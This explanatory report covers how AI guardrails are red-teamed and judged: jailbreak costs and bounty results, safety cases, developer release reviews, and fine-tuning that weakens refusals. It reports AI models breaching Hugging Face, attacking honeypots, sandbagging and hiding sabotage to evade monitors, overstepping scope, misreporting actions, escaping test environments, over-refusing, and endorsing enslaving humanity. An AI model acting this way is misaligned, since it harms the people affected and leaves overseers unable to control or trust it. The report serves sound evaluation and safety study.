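| Government institutes | They can use sensitive knowledge of real threats and compare developers | They have few staff and often little time before a release |
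| Public bounties | They attract many people with different ideas | Effort is uneven, and people stop where the payments stop |
| Automated testers | They can run the same attacks on many systems at low cost | They mostly find variations on what their designers thought of |

These groups often work together. A company that runs bounties may recruit professional red teamers, and most experts now use automated tools.

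Automation is especially useful for comparing systems, because the same attacks can be run on every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that automatically combined known attack elements. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

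Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Because the attacks were the same, the gap probably reflects real differences between the safeguards. The absolute figures are less reliable, since FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks and modelled an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

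### The campaigns against Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the best-documented red-teaming campaigns have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first campaign, Sharma and colleagues worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, from university professors to motivated newcomers, and told them how the system worked. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times.

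Participants tried to find a single attack that would get the model to answer ten questions about such weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the attack got answered. For each question, the researchers made a checklist of key information from an unguarded model's answers. A language model then scored each answer against the checklist, and an answer counted if it got at least half the unguarded model's average score. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had counted, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

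None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered. Nine got more than six answered, and some of these might have counted as universal jailbreaks under FAR.AI's looser definition. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report got more than five questions answered, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

The scores may overstate the attackers' success. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. But the rewards may have made the scores too low, since a participant who reached half the detail had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack. Results also varied greatly by question, with only four reports getting an answer to the hardest and more than 30 to the easiest.

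The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, about 14% against the model's own refusals, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. Most failed even without safety training, apparently because many had drifted so far from the original question that they were no longer harmful requests.

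The usual figure of "more than 3,000 hours" for this campaign is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, from usage logs calibrated with participants' own reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, so people who could earn more elsewhere may not have stayed engaged.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version that covered chemical weapons. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

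Cunningham and colleagues ran further campaigns against four versions of the system, this time with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a finding as high-risk if one attack produced answers to more than five questions that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. In the later campaigns they also paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail, which gave participants a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

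| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that got all eight questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

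The researchers compare findings per attempt because some systems received far more attempts than others. The earlier design had nearly four times as many findings per attempt as the production system, but with so few findings, the difference could be due to chance. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% probability of one or none. The classifiers also protected different Claude models in different campaigns, and halfway through the series the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

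The number of attempts can also be a misleading measure of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, or about 114 attempts an hour. Many of these were presumably small variations or came from scripts. A participant using a script can send thousands of nearly identical requests, which makes the system look more robust without testing it much more thoroughly.

Testing of the cascade showed that a bounty alone can miss attacks. No participant found an attack that got all eight questions answered, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report a similar success against the production system.

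### How long a bypass takes an expert

UK AISI has tested many developers' safeguards, so its results are the best available evidence on whether safeguards are improving. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

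The attack on the first model used a weakness that was already public, while the second model required a new attack. The 40-fold difference therefore mostly shows that the second developer had blocked the known attacks. This is useful because most people who misuse a chatbot will copy an attack instead of inventing one. But the comparison uses only one attack per model, and another team might have found a larger or smaller difference by luck.

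Biological misuse is also among the best-defended categories. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. UK AISI found similar gaps between developers, and open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the less well-defended closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

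By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and it found more in its 2026 cybersecurity tests. The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

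GPT-5.5's safeguards resisted experts for six hours and the earlier model's for seven, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first is for cybersecurity and the second is for biology. Misuse is harder to block in cybersecurity without also blocking honest programmers. Still, there is no sign in the 2026 results that safeguards now resist experts for weeks rather than hours, at least in cybersecurity.

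### Choosing a measure

A success rate is useful for comparing two versions of a guardrail against the same attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how well Astra would withstand repeated attempts. By the formula above, an attacker who made eight independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's separate classifiers should stop some of what the model lets through.

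The time an attack takes to develop matters more when the developer watches for suspicious accounts. If an attack takes seven hours to develop and the developer usually closes an account after one hour of blocked requests, the attacker needs a supply of new accounts. A red-teaming campaign will not show the benefit of closing accounts if testers keep theirs however often they are blocked. The campaign can measure that benefit by applying the normal rules for closing accounts to some of the testers.

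Measuring cost in dollars lets testers compare automated attacks with human ones and judge whether an attack is worth the attacker's money. FAR.AI cautions that its own figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its toolkit, not what anyone would pay for it. The skill needed is the hardest of these to measure, but it may matter most when the expected attacker has no training. The pharmacy chain would learn little from hearing that a professional broke its assistant in three hours unless it also knew whether an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

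These measures all describe the first person to find an attack. If that person publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes and little skill, as with the weakness that UK AISI exploited in 10 minutes. A guardrail that takes 100 hours to break but stays broken for six months could protect less than one that takes 10 hours to break and is repaired the same day. A decision based on time to bypass therefore also needs an estimate of time to repair.

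### When testers find nothing

Even if none of the pharmacy's 20 testers succeeds, as many as 14% of such customers might be able to succeed within eight hours, by the same calculation used for a filter with no misses. The chain's pass mark allows one success, in which case the true share could be as high as about 22%. To lower the upper bound to 5%, the chain would need about 60 testers and no successes.

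Total hours can make a campaign sound more thorough than it was. Twenty people working eight hours each work 160 hours in total, but no one works longer than eight. If an attack takes one person 30 hours of building on earlier failures, this campaign will almost certainly miss it. That is acceptable for the chain, because its threat model only covers attackers who work for up to eight hours, but not for a developer worried about a well-funded group. Active participants in Anthropic's first campaign averaged about 26 hours each. The universal jailbreaks that people later found for the earlier design took 27 hours on average.

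A clean result also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. FAR.AI's automated attacks found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI's experts had found several for GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI had fixed those in the meantime, so the two results don't conflict, but the experts' earlier success makes it hard to treat the clean automated result as proof of strength. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Much larger efforts can also miss weaknesses. According to SC Media, GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red teaming before its release in August 2025, and at least three groups of researchers then said they had jailbroken it.

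A red-teaming campaign that finds no weaknesses is more informative if the developer can show that the testers could have found one. One way is to have them attack an older version with a known weakness, without telling them about the weakness. If they miss it, their failure to break the new version is very little evidence that its guardrails work.

### Failures that attackers don't look for

Critics object, with some reason, that red teaming focuses on clever attacks while most users meet ordinary mistakes. Red teamers look for the worst thing a system will do, so the number of failures they find does not show how often failures happen. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that red teaming often covers fewer areas than automated tests do, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. A tester who asks only once will probably miss a fault that makes a model give the wrong dose in one answer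 out of 500.

Red teaming also does not detect over-refusal. In Anthropic's first campaign, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, but the prototype refused requests far too often for a commercial product.

The usual reply to this criticism is that nobody should rely on red teaming alone. The UK AI Security Institute treats it as one kind of evidence among several, and Cunningham and colleagues add that synthetic tests are not enough by themselves either. This reply answers the criticism only if developers pay for the other tests. The pharmacy chain needs its 20 testers to learn about misuse, but it will learn more about wrong doses from the 3,000 questions sampled from its telephone line. If it could afford only one of the two, testing with the telephone questions would probably protect more customers, since very few customers try to deceive a pharmacist.

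## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to proceed

The pharmacy chain set its pass marks before testing, so deciding mostly means comparing the results with those marks. If two of its 20 testers get usable advice on deceiving a pharmacist, the assistant fails and the chain delays the launch. The decision is harder for a developer whose model could help somebody build a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse. Whether that is long enough depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do.

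A safety case uses the test results to justify the decision to proceed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control case is an argument that the model has the capability but guardrails keep attackers from using it.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the guarded assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The argument covers only one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000.

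The evidence starts with red teaming. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that the novice would need answered. Red teamers try to get as many answered as they can, in any order, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without guardrails). This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many of their requests the model had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

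Account bans need a separate test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, which shows how large the penalty should be. The developer then combines all the curves and extends the trend to longer efforts.

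An uplift model turns this effort into harm. Uplift is the extra harm that the assistant makes possible:

uplift = expected harm with the guarded assistant − expected harm with no assistant

For each of the two cases, the model calculates expected harm R as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how common each length of effort is. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers.

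Guardrails change p(t). The model assumes that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unguarded assistant, but lose time getting them past the guardrails:

p_guarded(working time + evasion time) = p_unguarded(working time)

If evading an assistant's guardrails adds eight weeks to four weeks of an attacker's work, the attacker has the same chance of success after 12 weeks as they would have had after four with an unguarded assistant.

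### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt a certain attack, each success causes $20 million in damage, and red teaming suggests that the guardrails triple the time an attacker needs.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unguarded assistant | Chance of success, guarded assistant |
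|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 8% | 1.8% |

Someone who spends 36 weeks with the guarded assistant gets 12 weeks of work done, so their chance of success is 10%. Someone who gives up after four weeks has done less than two weeks of work, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds that quickly.

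Multiplying the averages by 50 attempts and $20 million gives an expected annual harm of $8 million with no assistant, $80 million with the unguarded assistant and $18 million with the guarded one. The uplift is $72 million without guardrails and $10 million with them. If T is $15 million, the developer can release the guarded assistant.

This result is fragile. If 100 people a year attempt the attack instead of 50, the uplift doubles to $20 million and the same guardrails are no longer good enough. Doubling the damage per success has the same effect. Both numbers come from surveys of experts, who have few real cases to learn from, so they are probably the weakest inputs.

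The evidence is also weak for the most persistent attackers. The 10% of attackers who keep going for 36 weeks account for $6 million of the $10 million uplift, and they spend 24 of those weeks getting around guardrails. Active participants in Anthropic's first bounty campaign averaged about 26 hours each, so the developer has to extrapolate from days of testing to months of effort.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. Too much caution is also a problem, because a model that always predicts disaster will "cry wolf". They also point out that experts can judge a case directly, without the calculation, when getting past the guardrails clearly takes more time than the assistant's help would save.

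The rest of the safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence for each. For several, including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, the evidence is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to believe that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The first was that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This has become less convincing since 2025, because Apollo Research has seen signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in as many as half its runs. The second reason, that a model is unlikely to have goals of its own that would lead it to help amateur attackers, still seems sound.

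### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release can become wrong in a day if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, so the imaginary developer keeps its red team and a bounty programme running after launch. Red teamers may search social media and black markets for new attacks, as real attackers would, and the developer feeds their results back into the uplift model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the result as a continuous signal of risk. If the forecast shows uplift rising above T, the developer has one month to repair the guardrails or restrict access.

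Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that made the guardrails useless overnight. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, a problem the paper leaves open. This gap is serious because the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest danger level did so in cybersecurity, where attacks can be quick.

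### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require an estimate of expected harm in deaths or dollars. When a model crosses one of its capability thresholds, staff compile a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI, the report should contain:

- the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, with the safeguards against each
- evidence of how well those safeguards work
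- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of this information

The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment if it finds that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can also ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different deployment conditions, such as fewer users. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

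The framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number, so careful readers of the same report could disagree. An explicit T would at least show what they disagreed about. But a number based on guesses about how many attackers exist could make the decision look more precise than it is.

The group also considers what other companies have released. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning resembles the subtraction in the uplift model, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from OpenAI's model. But the rule also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

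Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### The Hugging Face incident

A July 2026 incident showed why guardrails are needed before release. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face was mainly an internal research model the company had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A review limited to planned releases would not have covered it. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5, a day after an internal service that the model had misused became unstable and stopped.

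OpenAI's monitoring had not been running on that model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as employees' use of its strongest models, and had left out some training and other work that involved tools.

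OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had used in its public products at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had good enough guardrails but had not applied them at the stage where it needed them. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own failure, although two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published investigations.

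Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research in which its strongest models could run code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of that work. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) also links to a report that Anthropic's Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies.

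### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and paused much of the work on it. Later tests confirmed that it had. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

OpenAI then had to show that it had covered two routes to severe harm. The first was an attacker using Astra. The evidence for this route included jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused much more often than Sol, along with new filters and stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first.

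The second route is Astra attacking something without being asked. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the type of evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", which are tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent's work in the public product.

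On September 1, OpenAI announced that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it released the model two days later. The announcement gives the test results but not the pass marks. It shows that Astra did much better than Sol on the chosen tests, which is good evidence of improvement but weaker evidence that the improvement was enough.

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, however, Astra had sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI replied that Astra was less likely to break security rules in the first place. That may be true, but the decision to proceed then depends more on the model's trained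 behaviour, because the monitors meant to catch failures of that behaviour were less reliable.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the update was still only planned, and after a pause OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It could argue that these controls were the Critical standard the framework called for. But it described them mostly in general terms, so outsiders can't check whether the standard was in place before the work continued.

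Caution also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI needs different evidence about the model at each safety review in the three-stage process it described in November 2026. The table draws on the accounts by 日本時事新聞 and EconoTimes.

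| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | The stage begins with training |
| Employee use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Trained behaviour, filters and monitoring | Tests of whether the model gets round restrictions and whether monitors can detect it, plus replays of past coding work |
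| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Trained behaviour, filters and later investigation of suspicious accounts | More safety tests, automated attacks, a check of alerts from employee use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI changes its protections as its evidence about the model changes. Early in training, it doesn't trust the model to behave well, so it relies on isolation. Employees can't do real work with an isolated model, so by the second stage OpenAI needs good evidence about the model's behaviour. Letting employees use the model is risky because it can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Employee use also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't, because employees give the model real tasks without trying to make it fail.

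A review should test the response to an alarm as well as the alarm. On September 20, OpenAI detected a problem quickly but took too long to decide to stop the work. Its monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, and a person started checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's limit for its most serious alerts is 30 minutes.

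OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that written reviews should extend to training, with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The field has little experience with safety cases for advanced AI, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate over them as nascent.

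### A review that stopped a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had been expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported the actions it had taken.

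This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release. The company had a commercial reason to release the model, which failed because of its behaviour rather than a newly discovered dangerous ability. Both failures matter particularly for agents, because a user can't correct an agent that has overstepped if its report leaves that out.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy because nobody has to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable. But it makes the last release the standard, whether or not that release was safe enough. A new model could match its predecessor on every test and still be riskier, because a more capable agent can do more damage each time it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore also needs an absolute limit.

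### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set capability thresholds in advance and tied each one to safeguards that had to be in place before the company went further. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy moved away from that design and dropped the general promise to stop training if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections exist and how much risk remains. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

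One argument for the change is that a fixed threshold works badly when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had already run into this problem in 2025, when its tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons were inconclusive. In a Risk Report, the company can describe that uncertainty instead of giving the yes-or-no answer that a threshold requires. Anthropic also argued that a single company may be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards, and that if it alone stopped development, less careful developers would take the lead.

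The main criticism is that a report doesn't oblige anyone to stop. A threshold fixed in advance lets outsiders point to the moment when a company should have paused. Without one, risk can rise a little with each report, and each increase can seem acceptable compared with the last. The argument about competitors also applies to every leading developer, so if all of them accept it, none will stop alone.

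The two approaches could be combined. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a detailed risk estimate, as a Risk Report does, along with a risk level fixed in advance and a deadline for responding. Anthropic's argument against thresholds is stronger for capability thresholds, because capabilities are hard to measure, than for a stated limit on the remaining risk. That risk is also hard to estimate, but a company that publishes an estimate could also state the level at which it would stop.

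### Who judges the evidence

In all these decisions, the company that wanted to use or release the model also chose most of the tests and decided what counted as good enough. OpenAI defines and assesses its own "Critical" category, so it may not match what another developer would call equally dangerous.

Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that the board's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has the power to halt a release, and that its members are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions. This gives the committee different incentives from management's. But its members will usually learn about a model from reports by management's staff, so the power helps only if those reports are complete.

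Developers have reasonable arguments for deciding themselves whether the evidence is enough. They know their systems best, they can test every prototype, and publishing some of the evidence would help attackers. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a developer can reject its own model. But outsiders have found problems that the developer's tests missed. OpenAI's honeypot tests recorded no attacks by Astra, while the UK AI Security Institute recorded dozens in a different set-up. Anyone relying only on OpenAI's result would have overestimated how reliably the model stays within bounds.

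However, outside testing of safeguards is not guaranteed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI arranges it if the company thinks a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a closer form of review, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Unlike a red team that sees only the finished model, embedded assessors can talk to employees and may discover evidence that a Safeguards Report left out. They still depend on OpenAI for access, and being able to advise on a release does not mean they can block it.

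A government could have that power. OpenAI supports strengthening public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment. Courts may also impose safeguards, but only after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped their testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

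Outsiders can't yet block a release, but they can make a poor decision harder to defend. To do that, they would need to see the pass marks before testing starts, read the full Safeguards Report and be free to publish their disagreements. Even the pharmacy chain can easily separate the two roles by having the pharmacist responsible for patient safety approve the launch, instead of the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

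## How later changes weaken guardrails

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant passes every test and goes live. Over the next year, the developer replaces the model, an engineer swaps the filter for a cheaper compressed copy, and the product team lets customers upload photos. Each change could invalidate a test result that the launch decision relied on, even though nobody was trying to change the guardrails.

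### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit a model to one firm's work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then gave it 330 requests of kinds that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Of its answers, 31.8% received the worst of five harmfulness ratings. Adding 250 refusal examples to the training data lowered this to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the model never became as safe as it was before fine-tuning.

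Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained open models with 8 to 32 billion weights on 1,600 examples at a time. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the models went through three training runs on each dataset, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights:

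| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals, out of 21 | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 | 22 points (median) |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 | 22 points (median) |
| Code-Alpaca (programming requests) | 15 | 15 points (median) |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3 | A few points at most, except 23 to 35 in one model |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 | A few points at most |

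One likely reason for the pattern is that the instruction datasets show an assistant complying with all sorts of requests, while exam questions look nothing like harmful requests. A pharmacy that trained a model on its customer conversations would probably get results closer to those in the first rows than the last. Training all the weights weakened the guardrails more. Two models that complied with 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests before the training complied with 41% to 84% afterwards.

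Chance also affects the result, since runs that differed only in their random settings could end up 26 points apart. A test of one fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence about another made with the same data and training settings. The choice of training settings may matter even more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems that left its refusals intact in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Different training settings could explain this, since Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm.

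Fine-tuning can overwrite the weights behind a model's refusals because nothing in the new examples rewards keeping them. To test whether refusals weaken because the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned copies. On activations from the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every copy, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. On activations from just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the copies with weakened refusals.

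The distinction therefore survives, but it seems to have less influence on how the answer starts. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. It also suggests that a repair should preserve the link between the distinction and the refusal. *RefusalGuard* does roughly this by protecting the internal structure behind refusals during training, and its models kept much more of their safety while still doing well at maths. (Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data resists further training better, because the knowledge itself is missing.)

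Guard models can fail in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, producing unusable text instead. When the researchers added a penalty for disturbing the model's internal separation of harmful and harmless prompts, it refused 75%.

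Those percentages come from only 20 prompts, with refusals counted by keyword search. General instructions are also unusual training data for a classifier, so a firm that trains its filter on labelled examples may lose much less. The firm should still rerun the filter's original test.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour unrelated to that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

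The selected set had only eight questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the change was.

In a control experiment that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to a user who hadn't asked for it, much as the models trained on cheese preferences learned different values from identical examples.

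Flawed code can be harmful as training data, and a firm could use some by accident, for instance by training a coding assistant on old programs that nobody has checked. The effect might be weaker if most of the programs were sound.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty while it ran lowered the rate to 20.8% at best. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more effective method, which blocks a small set of the model's internal directions throughout fine-tuning. This lowered the rate from 27.7% to 0% in one experiment, but developers have to apply it before the damage occurs.

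According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. The paper treats emergent misalignment as a different failure from lost refusals. The two failures need different tests, because a list of harmful requests would probably miss a model that refuses them all but gives dangerous advice in response to an innocent question.

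### Compressed copies

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Such copies are usually nearly as capable as the original, and firms often test only their capability.

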